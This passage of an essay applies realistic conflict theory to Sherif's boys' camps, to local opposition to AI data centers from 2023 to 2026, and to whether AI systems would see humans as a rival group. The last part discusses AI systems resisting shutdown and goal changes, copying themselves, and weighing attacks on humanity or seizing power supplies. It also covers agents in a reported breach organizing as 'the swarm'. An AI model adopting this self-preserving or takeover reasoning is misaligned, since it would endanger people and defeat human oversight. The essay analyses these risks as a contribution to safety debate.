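Doug Griset, who later became a county judge, was an emerging leader of the Panthers in 1953. The staff made him catcher in a baseball game, though he was small for his age and had no protective gear. A boy running in from third base flattened him. Two nights later, on a camping trip, he woke the staff four times with stomach pains. At four in the morning they marched him through the woods to the dispensary, and his parents eventually collected him from hospital. He told Perry that he felt "used," though not abused. Another former camper, Walt, was still uneasy about helping to smash an old piano with bricks while no adult stepped in. Others had good memories, including one who remembered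 riding in the back of the truck with both groups near the end of Robbers Cave.

None of this can establish lasting harm. The New Statesman reports that a man called Dwayne wondered whether the camp had taught a mild boy to settle disputes by fighting, but boys learn that in many places. In the same article, a baseball knocks Griset out and he wakes in the camp's medical wing, which doesn't match the story he told earlier. In the podcast, Perry puts the night raid after the end of the tournament, but the 1961 book puts it two days before. In *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative*, Perry (2018) acknowledges the limits of her evidence. The archive had blacked out the boys' names, she interviewed only those she could find who were willing to talk, and in places she added dialogue and inferred feelings. But she found that the men's memories agreed surprisingly well with the official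 record, which is some reassurance that both are accurate.

Humphreys objects that Perry set out to find bad news, and argues that people at the time would not have thought the camps unreasonable because the United States had no National Research Act until 1974. The point about the law is fair, but the claim about what people thought is doubtful, because some people did object at the time. Two cooks at Robbers Cave threatened to quit unless Sherif stopped the swearing and food throwing. The staff also noted bedwetting, homesickness and boys running away. The researchers knew at the time that some of the children were miserable, which was reason enough to stop even without a law requiring it.

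### Does Middle Grove refute the theory?

Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, make the most interesting case for Sherif, because they accept that the staff faked a raid at Middle Grove in 1953 and still think that the camp supports him. They compare it with Robbers Cave in 1954. The Middle Grove boys made friends first and thought of themselves as one camp, so they took the contests in a friendly spirit. The Robbers Cave groups had no such bond, and the same kind of contest led to flag burning. Platow and Hunter also cite the English scouts, who knew one another and stayed on decent terms. On this view, competition produces hostility unless the people competing already see themselves as one group.

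This is plausible, but the camp of 1949 spoils the comparison:

| | 1949 | 1953 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys made friends before the staff divided them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff tried to make each group blame the other | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly by timing arrivals |
| Whom the boys blamed | The other group | The staff | The other group |
| Hostility outside the games | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Reconciliation | Partial, against a common enemy | Not attempted | Largely |

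The boys in 1949 also made friends first and fought anyway, so friendship can't be the whole difference. The row about blame best matches the hostility. Three camps are too few to settle the question, particularly since the researchers also changed the kind of boy, the size of the staff and their own behavior between the second and third camps.

Middle Grove is evidence against the claim that competition is enough to produce enmity. The two teams knew that only one could win the knives, and a group of adults worked hard to make them enemies, but the boys did not become enemies. They cared enough about the prize to accuse the scorers of cheating, so indifference to it doesn't explain the result. Platow and Hunter write that competition "in and of itself" can produce prejudice. None of the three camps can show this, because competition was never the only influence on the boys.

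Perry finds it ironic that a conflict did break out, but between the boys and the men, so that in her view Sherif's theory came true without his noticing. She is partly right. The men kept the boys from things they wanted, such as their friends and a fair game, and the boys' anger at the men drew the teams together, much as Campbell's propositions about threat would lead one to expect. But the boys and the researchers were not competing for a scarce good that only one side could have. The episode therefore fits the broad version of the theory, in which people turn on any group they see as an obstacle, but has little bearing on the narrow version about scarcity. No one predicted it, either. Sherif expected the Panthers to hate the Pythons, and if the theory counts as confirmed whichever group the boys turned against, their turning against the men gives it little support.

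We learn more from Middle Grove about how a loss leads to hatred. When a boy finds his tent wrecked, whom he comes to hate depends on who he thinks did it. The Panthers and Pythons could ask each other, and they believed the denial, although a guilty team would have denied it too. Perhaps they did so because each side had friends on the other, or because they had already caught the staff behaving oddly. The 1954 plan was designed to keep the boys from discovering the staff's involvement by comparing accounts. Sherif seems to have understood that hostility between the groups depended on keeping that involvement hidden.

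Reicher and Haslam defend a more general claim, and I think they are mostly right. They value the camps for showing that the situation had changed the boys, though an outsider who arrived halfway through would have taken them for vicious children. Perry's evidence does not refute this. Harvey's athletes may have been more competitive than most, but they were doing well at school and at home, and within days of meeting they were filling socks with stones. Reicher and Haslam accept that the adults were part of the situation, since boys who see men ignore a fight will conclude that fighting is allowed. But the evidence no longer justifies Sherif's choice of the tournament as the part that mattered most.

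The camp staff arranged quarrels between the groups and shut off their water. This also makes the camp a worse model of relations between nations, which have no comparable authority over them. Robbers Cave is closer to a workplace or a colony, where people with power over two groups can gain by setting them against each other.

The archives cast less doubt on the reconciliation at Robbers Cave than on the hostility, partly because the researchers had always said that they staged the blocked tap and the stalled truck. Perry thinks that the boys were simply relieved when the men let them cooperate again. If the men had kept the quarrel going by blocking invitations and not stopping raids, some of the improvement may have come from their no longer doing so. But the boys were still throwing mashed potatoes at each other three days after the tournament, when the men had nothing more to gain from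 a fight, and they stopped only after they had begun to work together. The reconciliation happened only once, though, since the boys of 1949 went home with grudges and those of 1953 had no quarrel with each other to mend.

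## People and data centers in competition, 2023 to 2026

Since about 2023, the companies that build AI have wanted far more electricity, water and land than before, and many people who live near the planned sites want them to build elsewhere. This competition is a useful test of Sherif's theory because nobody arranged it, whereas his staff had to arrange the contests at his camps. The rivals on both sides are people, since companies order the power and buy the land, and today's AI systems do not claim any of it for themselves.

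### What a data center uses

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI. The computers need power day and night and give off heat, which operators often remove by evaporating water. Most statistics cover data centers of every kind, but AI accounts for much of the growth. According to the International Energy Agency's summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centers.

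In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study for the US Department of Energy, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total. Their central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent, within a range of 521 to 843 TWh. On that forecast, data centers would account for a third of the growth in American electricity use. The International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of global demand, up from 485 TWh in 2025.

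The national figures for water are less alarming than the local ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) gives an estimate that data centers directly used 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times the 2014 figure. A large, 100-megawatt data center may use as much water in a day as 2,600 households, and nearly all data centers buy water from the same public systems as their neighbors. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) reports that forecasters expect water rates in Newton County, Georgia, to rise by 33 percent over two years.

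The power plants that supply data centers also use water. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports an estimate of 300 billion liters a year for 472 large American data centers, about three quarters of it used to generate their electricity. The remaining quarter, about 20 billion gallons, is close to the figure for direct use. Estimates of the power plants' share vary widely, partly because hydroelectric dams lose so much water. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that the highest estimates include dams.

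Epoch AI, a research organization, measured the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, at 3.5 square kilometers and Meta's site in Louisiana at 11, which is a lot of land for one rural community to lose. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) reports that United Nations University researchers project a worldwide total of 14,500 square kilometers by 2030, but this is the land needed to supply the electricity. The blogger Masley points out that such totals depend heavily on the power source, because gas plants need far less land than solar panels.

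### What Texas households might pay

Texas has its own power grid, so it is easier there than in most places to see who is competing with whom. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the completion of all 371 data center projects on a list they used. About a fifth of that capacity already operates. Around the summer peak of 2023, existing customers used between 35 and 85 gigawatts. The data centers would add 33 to 38 gigawatts at every hour, making up nearly a third of combined demand at the busiest times and about half at the quietest.

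By their estimate, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the 2023 peak season, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices, and the rest from charges for new power lines. If companies could build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents, or $9.20 a month. Many announced projects will never open, but even with only a quarter of the planned load, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for the full load.

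These results come from a model of a future grid, and the industry can point to different results from the past. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centers slightly lowered American household rates between 2015 and 2024. Their explanation is that much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a town's grid costs $100 a year and its households buy 1,000 kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of that cost. If a data center buys another 250, the share falls to 8 cents. But if the town first has to spend $40 on a new line, the share rises to 11.2 cents.

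Two of the three researchers work at the power industry's research institute. They also had to infer cause indirectly, from the length of highway planned in each state in 1947, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways. Their simpler comparisons within states show almost no effect. It is therefore safer to conclude that data centers did not raise household rates on average than that they lowered them. Evidence from Virginia supports this, since data centers use over 20 percent of the state's electricity and its rates rose about as much as the average. Watten and colleagues warn that equipment shortages could reverse the effect.

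That may already have happened in the region served by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in later years. Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). Utility Dive (2026) reports that the cost attributed to data centers came to $10.48 per megawatt-hour from January to July 2026, or 9 percent of the wholesale price. If suppliers passed all of it on, a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month.

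Both findings can be right, because auction costs made up only 6.5 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2024, the last year Watten and colleagues studied, but about 16 percent in 2025. The monitor called the effect on other customers ["significant and irreversible"]. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes the region's risk of running short of power mainly to data centers.

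### The reaction at the polls

By November 2025, a national poll cited in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) had found that 44 percent of Americans supported data centers and 42 percent opposed them. In 2026, the share opposed to a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January to half by October, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In NBC's November exit poll, 76 percent opposed a data center in their community. CBS also found 76 percent opposed, including 62 percent of Republicans.

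Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The same group counted 45, worth $68 billion, in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The climate company Relae, which counts only projects that opponents stopped, found 16 from July to September, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). These are losses for the companies, but Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* shows that the opposition has not stopped the construction boom.

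Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide pauses on new data centers in early 2026, and Maine's came within one House vote of passing. By September, New York's governor had announced a moratorium on new "hyperscale" centers, the largest kind, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). In Ireland, where data centers used 21 percent of metered electricity in 2023, the grid operator had already paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028.

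On November 3, voters in ten American states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, tracked them all:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
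| Pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |

Data centers also became an issue in the midterm campaigns, mostly because of utility bills. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio." In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new approvals. Gioino (2026) notes in *‘People really effing hate data centers’* that some Republicans took similar positions.

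It is harder to say how many votes this changed. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but in a survey that OpenAI paid for, only 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue. In the same survey, half the respondents rated how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some." The other half were first given the option of saying that it had not influenced them at all, and the figure fell to 33 percent. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argues that the issue mattered, but Democrats did well generally, so the victories of those who campaigned on it are weak evidence that it won them votes.

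### Costs, beliefs and the choice of target

The theory predicts more opposition where competition is sharper, and the evidence is mixed. Data centers have pushed up costs in PJM's region, which includes Wilmington, Ohio, where about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn four rezonings. But in Alhambra, California, far from PJM's region, 83 percent voted for a data center ban. Opposition groups are active in 49 states, while Pew Research Center finds that 39 percent of planned data centers are in counties that have none yet. Many opponents are therefore reacting to competition they expect.

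In PJM's auction of December 2025, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, and $6.2 billion of that came from data centers that had not been built yet, Utility Dive reports. Buyers had to pay for power plants to meet the forecast demand. The usual distinction between real and perceived competition does not hold here, because a belief about future data centers raised actual prices, although that belief came from utilities' forecasts rather than residents' fears.

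Residents' beliefs about their own bills seem less accurate. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that adding the same 5 gigawatts at any of six locations raised the average wholesale price in Texas by nearly the same amount, as long as the grid could expand to serve it. A town that pushes a data center into the next county may therefore save little on electricity. In New Jersey, voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. Noise, lost farmland, local water rates and a mistaken belief that the nearest data center costs the most can all explain that pattern more easily than shared electricity costs can.

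Nobody seems to have compared opposition with measured changes in bills, town by town, while separately asking residents what they believe. Such a study would settle this question. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reviews the research, which it calls limited, and concludes that most communities accept data centers conditionally, depending on what they expect to gain and lose.

The anger also has several targets. In the OpenAI-funded survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry, at 23 percent, while 15 percent named harms from AI. More people said their vote had been affected by politicians who weren't listening (28 percent) than by the data centers themselves (23 percent). This resembles Middle Grove, where the boys turned on the adults who ran the contest. ITIF suspects that the practical complaints are partly a pretext, and calls water a "convenient hook" for people who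 oppose data centers or AI in general. That is probably true of some activists, but if hostility to AI were the main motive, New Jersey voters should have objected to data centers in other states nearly as much as to those in their own town.

Little of this is hostility. A vote against a rezoning denies a company only the site, and most poll questions are about whether people want a building nearby, not what they think of its owners or workers. Wilmington is the nearest exception, because people voted against the rezoning even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed before the election, though the rezoning would still have let another developer in. The tallies of blocked projects and petition signatures don't cover threats to councillors or damage to building sites, so they can't show that the dispute has stayed peaceful everywhere. The IEA notes that attackers have targeted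 data centers in war zones, but that reflects hostility between the warring sides.

### Offers that people refuse

If people oppose data centers because of what they lose, compensation should help. Scott's *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (2026) records supporters' claims of large gains in growth, jobs and tax revenue, and AgWeb's *Land Rush* mentions reports of $20 million to more than $150 million a year in local taxes. But permanent jobs are often few, and a data center may give its neighbors little reason to depend on it. The Hindu weavers in Jha's Indian ports, by contrast, had neighboring merchants who sold their cloth.

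Several landowners have refused large sums for their land. Mervin Raudabaugh, an 85-year-old Pennsylvania farmer, turned down $15 million for 261 acres and instead took about $2 million from a trust that will keep the land as farmland. *The AI Data Center Boom Is Coming for Farmers*, by the campaign group Food & Water Watch, describes a Kentucky farmer who refused $8 million. These stories are poor evidence of how landowners generally respond to such offers, because farmers who accept rarely make the news. Payments to landowners also don't reach most opponents. The seller gets the purchase price and the county gets the taxes, but households across the grid share the higher power costs.

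Cheaper power would reach more of them. In March 2026 the White House issued a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge," which seven large technology companies signed, but opposition in the Politico poll still rose between January and October. It might have risen faster without the pledge. PJM's monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that other customers stop paying for it.

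New power supply can lower bills without winning public support. The gas plants in the Texas model would cut the increase in household bills by almost half, but people would have to live near them. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters rejected a deal the village had agreed to for two data centers and a gas plant.

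## Whether AI systems would treat humans as a rival group

In the disputes over data centers, people compete with companies, and no AI system claims power or land for itself. Realistic conflict theory seems to predict that if some future AI systems pursued goals that required electricity, computer chips and land that people also need, they would become hostile to us.

Applying the prediction to AI systems requires definitions of "want" and "enmity" that don't depend on feelings. An AI system can be said to want a result if it picks actions that lead to it and tries another way when blocked. It shows enmity if it harms people even when it gains nothing else from the harm.

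The argument for hostility has four premises:

1. The AI systems form a group to which people do not belong.
2. The goals of that group clash with ours.
3. The AI systems represent the clash as a threat that comes from humans.
4. This representation produces enmity toward humans as such.

Campbell proposed a similar chain for human groups. If any of the four steps is false, it doesn't follow that AI systems would hate us, though they might still do us great harm.

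### Would AI systems form a group?

By Sherif's definition, a group needs roles and shared norms. A million copies of one model answering strangers' emails have neither, so they are more like people in a queue. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) describes how AI systems could organize. They might strike against the companies that employ them, pool money in digital currencies, make joint decisions by online poll, and eventually pay for a police force to protect them from people and rogue AIs. He doesn't think they would need a government to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. He suggests that people and AI systems might then be like two ethnic groups in one country.

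Most of this is speculation, but AI agents have already organized themselves on a smaller scale. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) cites an investigation of a recent breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which found that the agents involved had spontaneously collaborated and developed a social structure. They called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on one another to follow the group's norms. This comes close to Sherif's definition of a group, but it is evidence of loyalty within the group, not of hostility toward outsiders.

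Goldstein intends his analysis to cover a single very capable system too, because he thinks the structure of the conflict matters more than the structure of the parties. That is reasonable for war, but not for the hostility that Sumner and Sherif described, because a lone system has no fellow members to be loyal to and no deserters to punish.

Competing groups could each include both AI systems and people. AI systems from rival companies would compete for the same chips, and each might have more in common with its own company's staff than with the other companies' systems. At Diab's camp in Lebanon, Christian and Muslim boys fought by team rather than by religion because the prizes went to teams.

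### Would their goals clash with ours?

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being unplugged because it could then play no more games, and it would try to break into other machines and copy itself because more computers would let it play more and better games. The robot's goal has nothing to do with people, but pursuing it brings the robot into conflict with them.

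One objection is that many goals have an end. A system that books a flight needs no more resources once it has the ticket. Another is that developers train AI systems to want what people want. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that an imperfect attempt creates another conflict. A system whose goals overlap with its company's by 40 percent is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company therefore has good reason to turn off or retrain the first system, which would prevent that system from reaching its goals.

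This suggests that the first serious clash could be over control of the AI system itself. That clash would be close to zero-sum, and it could happen even if everyone had plenty of electricity. Goldstein also thinks that AI systems may not care much about territory or physical resources, and that humans and AI systems might fight over information or large parts of the internet instead. Such a conflict would fit Sherif's broad idea that groups become hostile when they block each other's goals better than it would fit Sumner's picture of neighbors short of supplies.

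### Would they see humans as the threat?

AI systems would surely treat humans as rivals in the limited sense of representing them as a possible threat. A chess program represents the opposing queen as a threat, and a system that plans ahead will take into account that people can switch it off. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

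Campbell's chain requires the system to attribute the threat to a whole group. If an engineer shuts down a system's copies, the system could blame the engineer, the company, the law that makes it the company's property, or humanity. Most people have no say in the matter, and a well-informed system would know that. At Middle Grove, the Panthers and Pythons stayed on good terms because they worked out that the staff had wrecked the tent. A system with better information than the boys had might be even less likely to blame the wrong party. But a system that learned about the world from human writing may have learned our habit of blaming whole peoples for what a few of them did.

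### Would the threat produce enmity?

The weakest premise is that AI systems would come to hate a group that threatened them, as people often do. Planning does not require hatred. Harming people more than a goal requires uses up time and energy, and Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would tend to eliminate whatever wastes resources by their own standards. Such systems would therefore tend to avoid unnecessary harm to people unless they valued it for its own sake.

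The argument describes an ideal planner, but today's language models began by learning to predict text that people wrote, including a great deal about feuds, wars and revenge. A planner built on such a model could carry over some of the human pattern of hostility between groups, even if it served no purpose. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it does.

### Harm without hatred

Many people who worry about powerful AI don't base their concern on the claim that it would hate us. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. He made the same point in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), adding that a system that left people alive would give up whatever else it could have done with the same matter. Caplan agreed that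 AIs are not "automatically nice."

In a 2025 article, Goldstein writes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, because a vastly stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI that is short of energy and much more efficient than people at every task would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

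A village whose deeper well dries out the gardens below can harm its neighbors without hating them, but it can stop when the rains come. An AI might never have a reason to stop. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Because there are infinitely many, it could always use more chips and power. Such an AI could be as deadly to humans as one that hated them, and for as long, even if it were indifferent to them.

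Competition for resources doesn't always lead an AI system to attack. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the choice depends on how much the system expects to gain by cooperating compared with attacking. Suppose cooperation is worth 30 to a system, winning a fight is worth 100, and losing is worth nothing. If it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a fight is worth 20 on average, so it gains more by cooperating. If its chance is 60 percent, a fight is worth 60, so it gains more by attacking. A weaker system is therefore less dangerous, because it has less reason to attack and is less likely to win if it does.

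### Making peace pay

If AI systems would attack only when it benefited them, people could try to make peace more beneficial. Goldstein starts from Fearon's bargaining model. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning everything, and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each side can then expect 40 percent of the original total from a war, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that.

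He thinks that people and AI systems would find such deals unusually hard to reach. Nobody can turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and the two sides have no past wars to learn from. Many people might also assume that AI systems will always be docile. In the example, people certain of victory would expect 80 percent from a war while the AI systems still expected 40, so no division could satisfy both.

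Deals would also be hard to keep, because AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps, and the weaker side has reason to attack before the gap grows. Some bargains would also change who is stronger in every later dispute. Accepting an off switch would weaken AI systems, while permission to improve themselves would strengthen them. Goldstein proposes that people measure AI capabilities better, cap their growth, and design systems that analyze information as people do. He also suggests giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics.

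Salib and Goldstein propose something less ambitious. They think that under present law people and capable AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Trade could change that. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and each shows what one side gets:

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
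|---|---|---|
| No trade: keep the peace | 40 | 0 |
| No trade: attack | 70 | 20 |
| Trade: keep the peace | 100 | 0 |
| Trade: attack | 70 | 20 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, since it gets 70 instead of 40 if the other side keeps the peace and 20 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. If peace also brings years of profitable trade, a side should keep the peace when it expects the other to do the same, but it should still attack if it expects an attack. Trade therefore makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

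They therefore want the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies can. A company might supply an AI system with computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and a court could enforce the deal. They don't think a right not to be switched off would be enough, because one side would lose whatever the other gained, and AI systems would have no reason to believe that people would honor it for long. A promise never to destroy each other would be no more credible, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

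Salib and Goldstein cite Jha's work on the Indian ports as evidence that trade can bring peace. However, peace in the ports lasted because Hindu weavers could not copy what Muslim merchants did. That condition would not hold between humans and an AI that can do every human job better.

Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI might hire people for the same reason, depending on which resource it is short of.

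If the prime-finding AI is short of chips, it gains by trading with people. Repairing a server itself would take computing time in which it could find 100 primes. A human repairer uses no chips and will accept a vaccine formula that the AI can produce in the time it takes to find ten. But the AI might instead be short of electricity, and a robot might use one unit of power for the repair when a person needs five units to live while doing it. If each unit yields 100 primes, the AI gives up 100 primes by using the robot and 500 by using the person. It would rather use the robot, and it would also gain by taking the electricity that everyone else uses. Peace through trade is therefore least reliable when AI and people compete for energy, or for land that people need for food.

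The most serious objection is that any such peace would end once AI systems became powerful enough. Salib and Goldstein accept this for an AI that could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from human work, but they think such an AI would have to be extremely powerful, because it would have to win before people could destroy the things it wanted. Greater ability could also make trade more attractive, because the more valuable an AI's time is, the more it gains by leaving lesser jobs to others. A very able system might also end its own shortage of energy by building fusion reactors.

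They would not give AI systems a right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or general privacy, and the other rights would depend on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous. These limits hold only while courts and police are strong enough to enforce them, and they are weakest when people would need them most. Fearon's example of the village that is building a fort has the same problem.

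Salib and Goldstein reply that rights can at worst delay a war, because AI systems of moderate power would attack at once if they had no rights. They admit that a delay could be disastrous if a system used the time and money to become unbeatable. Whether rights help therefore depends on how strong an AI is when it receives them. People can control a weak AI without giving it rights, and Salib and Goldstein write that against an overwhelming one "we are dead either way." But if capabilities are as hard to measure as Goldstein says, people might not know how strong a given system is.

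### A simulated town divided in two

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, used language models to test whether the perception of threat leads to hostility. They built a virtual town of 25 agents, each run by a language model that played a resident with their own personality, and divided the town into two minimal groups. The agents stood for human townspeople, so neither group represented AI systems.

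The agents planned, talked and went about the town for three simulated days while the researchers kept inserting statements into what each agent perceived and remembered. Some agents received statements that the other group threatened their safety and resources, which psychologists call a realistic threat. Others received statements that the other group threatened their values and traditions, which is called a symbolic threat. Some received both kinds of statement, and some received statements denying both threats.

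Realistic threat was the most reliable cause of hostile acts. Its estimated effect was about twice that of symbolic threat (0.33 against 0.16 on the scale of the statistical model). If agents already perceived a realistic threat, adding a symbolic one made almost no difference. Symbolic threat increased hostility mainly by making agents favor their own group, whereas realistic threat also increased it directly. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined. Hateful talk did not lead to more hostile acts later.

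Abdurahman and colleagues also recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network, while it read short scenes. They subtracted the average for harmless scenes from the average for threatening ones, which gave them one pattern for realistic threat and another for symbolic threat. They found a hostility pattern in a similar way. Adding the hostility pattern to the model's activations raised the average hostility of its responses from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Adding either threat pattern also increased hostility, but much less. Symbolic threat had a slightly larger effect than realistic threat in this test, so only the behavior in the town supports the claim that realistic threat matters more.

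The simulation supports one step in Campbell's theory, that perceived threat leads to hostility. It doesn't test whether competition leads to perceived threat, because the residents were not short of anything and the researchers supplied the belief that they were threatened. The statements also combined lost resources with physical danger, and most people would react strongly to physical danger even without competition.

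It is also unclear whether the experiment measured the model's own psychology or that of the people whose writing it learned from. A novelist can write a convincing feud without being quarrelsome, and a model playing a frightened townsman may only be reproducing what people have written about frightened townsmen. The researchers chose a Mistral model because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. Still, the difference between playing a hostile character and being hostile matters less once an agent can send emails or control machines, because the harm to people would be the same.

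### Do models treat humans as outsiders?

Other experiments have found that language models reproduce human biases between groups. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared sentences that models wrote about "us" and about "them." It reports that, for the smallest version of the Pythia model, the odds of a negative sentence were 2.85 times higher when it was about "them." In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), Dong, Chin and colleagues assigned social identities to models and found that bias against the outgroup was as strong as favoritism toward the ingroup. In these experiments too, the groups were human, such as liberals and conservatives.

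In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 AI agents a version of Tajfel's booklets for dividing points. The agents favored their own group when the other group was also made up of agents. When they were told that the other group was entirely human, the bias disappeared in all three kinds of payoff table. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly that overrides their bias, but only when they believe they are dealing with people. The bias could return if the models were unsure.

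Soffer and colleagues measured whose mistakes models would copy. Each of 12 models answered questions after seeing seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one:

| Who gave the wrong answer | Models that copied it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
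| Models of the same family | 16.4% |
| GPT models, a different family | 6.9% |
| The model's own color group | 16.4% |
| The other color group | 4.2% |

The models followed other AI systems more than unlabeled participants, but they did not follow humans significantly less than unlabeled ones. They discounted the answers of a rival model family, and most of all the answers of a group that differed only in color. The bias was smaller than in people. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, people copied an obviously wrong answer 32 percent of the time when it came from others with no group identity, 58 percent when it came from their own group, and 8 percent when it came from another group.

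Soffer and colleagues suggest that humans may not have received the penalty because models are trained to defer to people. Alternatively, the models may have treated the unlabeled participants as human, which would make the two conditions much the same. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most of the group effects shrank and were no longer significant. That is somewhat reassuring, since agents that carry out long tasks usually reason first.

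The experiments measured trust, by whether models copied an answer, and favoritism, by how they divided points, but not hostility. On this evidence, models pick up group bias from a trivial label, but for now they treat humans better than they treat other outsiders. The better treatment of humans seems to depend on training, which companies can change, and on models recognizing that someone is human.

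### What hatred would add

If an AI lacked overwhelming power, hostility between it and humans would make an attack more likely and a settlement harder to reach. Hostility would add nothing to the danger from an AI with overwhelming power, which could kill everyone even if it were indifferent to them.

In the earlier example, the system expected 30 from cooperation, and a 20 percent chance of winning made a fight worth only 20. If the system also valued the harm to people at 15, whether it won or lost, the fight would be worth 35, and attacking would be the system's better option.

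Hostility can also prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose a trade would give an AI 5 units and people 8. An indifferent AI accepts, because it gains 5 and doesn't care what people get. An AI that counts every unit people gain as a unit lost values the trade at −3 and refuses. Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on such trades, so it could fail with a hostile AI even if it worked perfectly with an indifferent one.

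Wars could also become harder to limit. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling in arguing that enemies limit wars by not crossing conspicuous lines that both recognize, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory like ours, so the two sides may find no such lines. In his example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3, so each side does best to hold back if the other does. But if one side valued the extra destruction at 0.2, total war against a restrained enemy would be worth 0.5 to it, and it would no longer have reason to hold back.

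An AI could also come to value revenge for practical reasons. Omohundro credits Shulman with the point that a system may gain by changing its own goals so that it values punishing anyone who has harmed it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and then letting others know. Others will hesitate to attack a system that is certain to retaliate. But if somebody attacks anyway, the system will retaliate even though it no longer gains anything by doing so. This would be a kind of spite, but directed only at the attacker and not at humans as a group.

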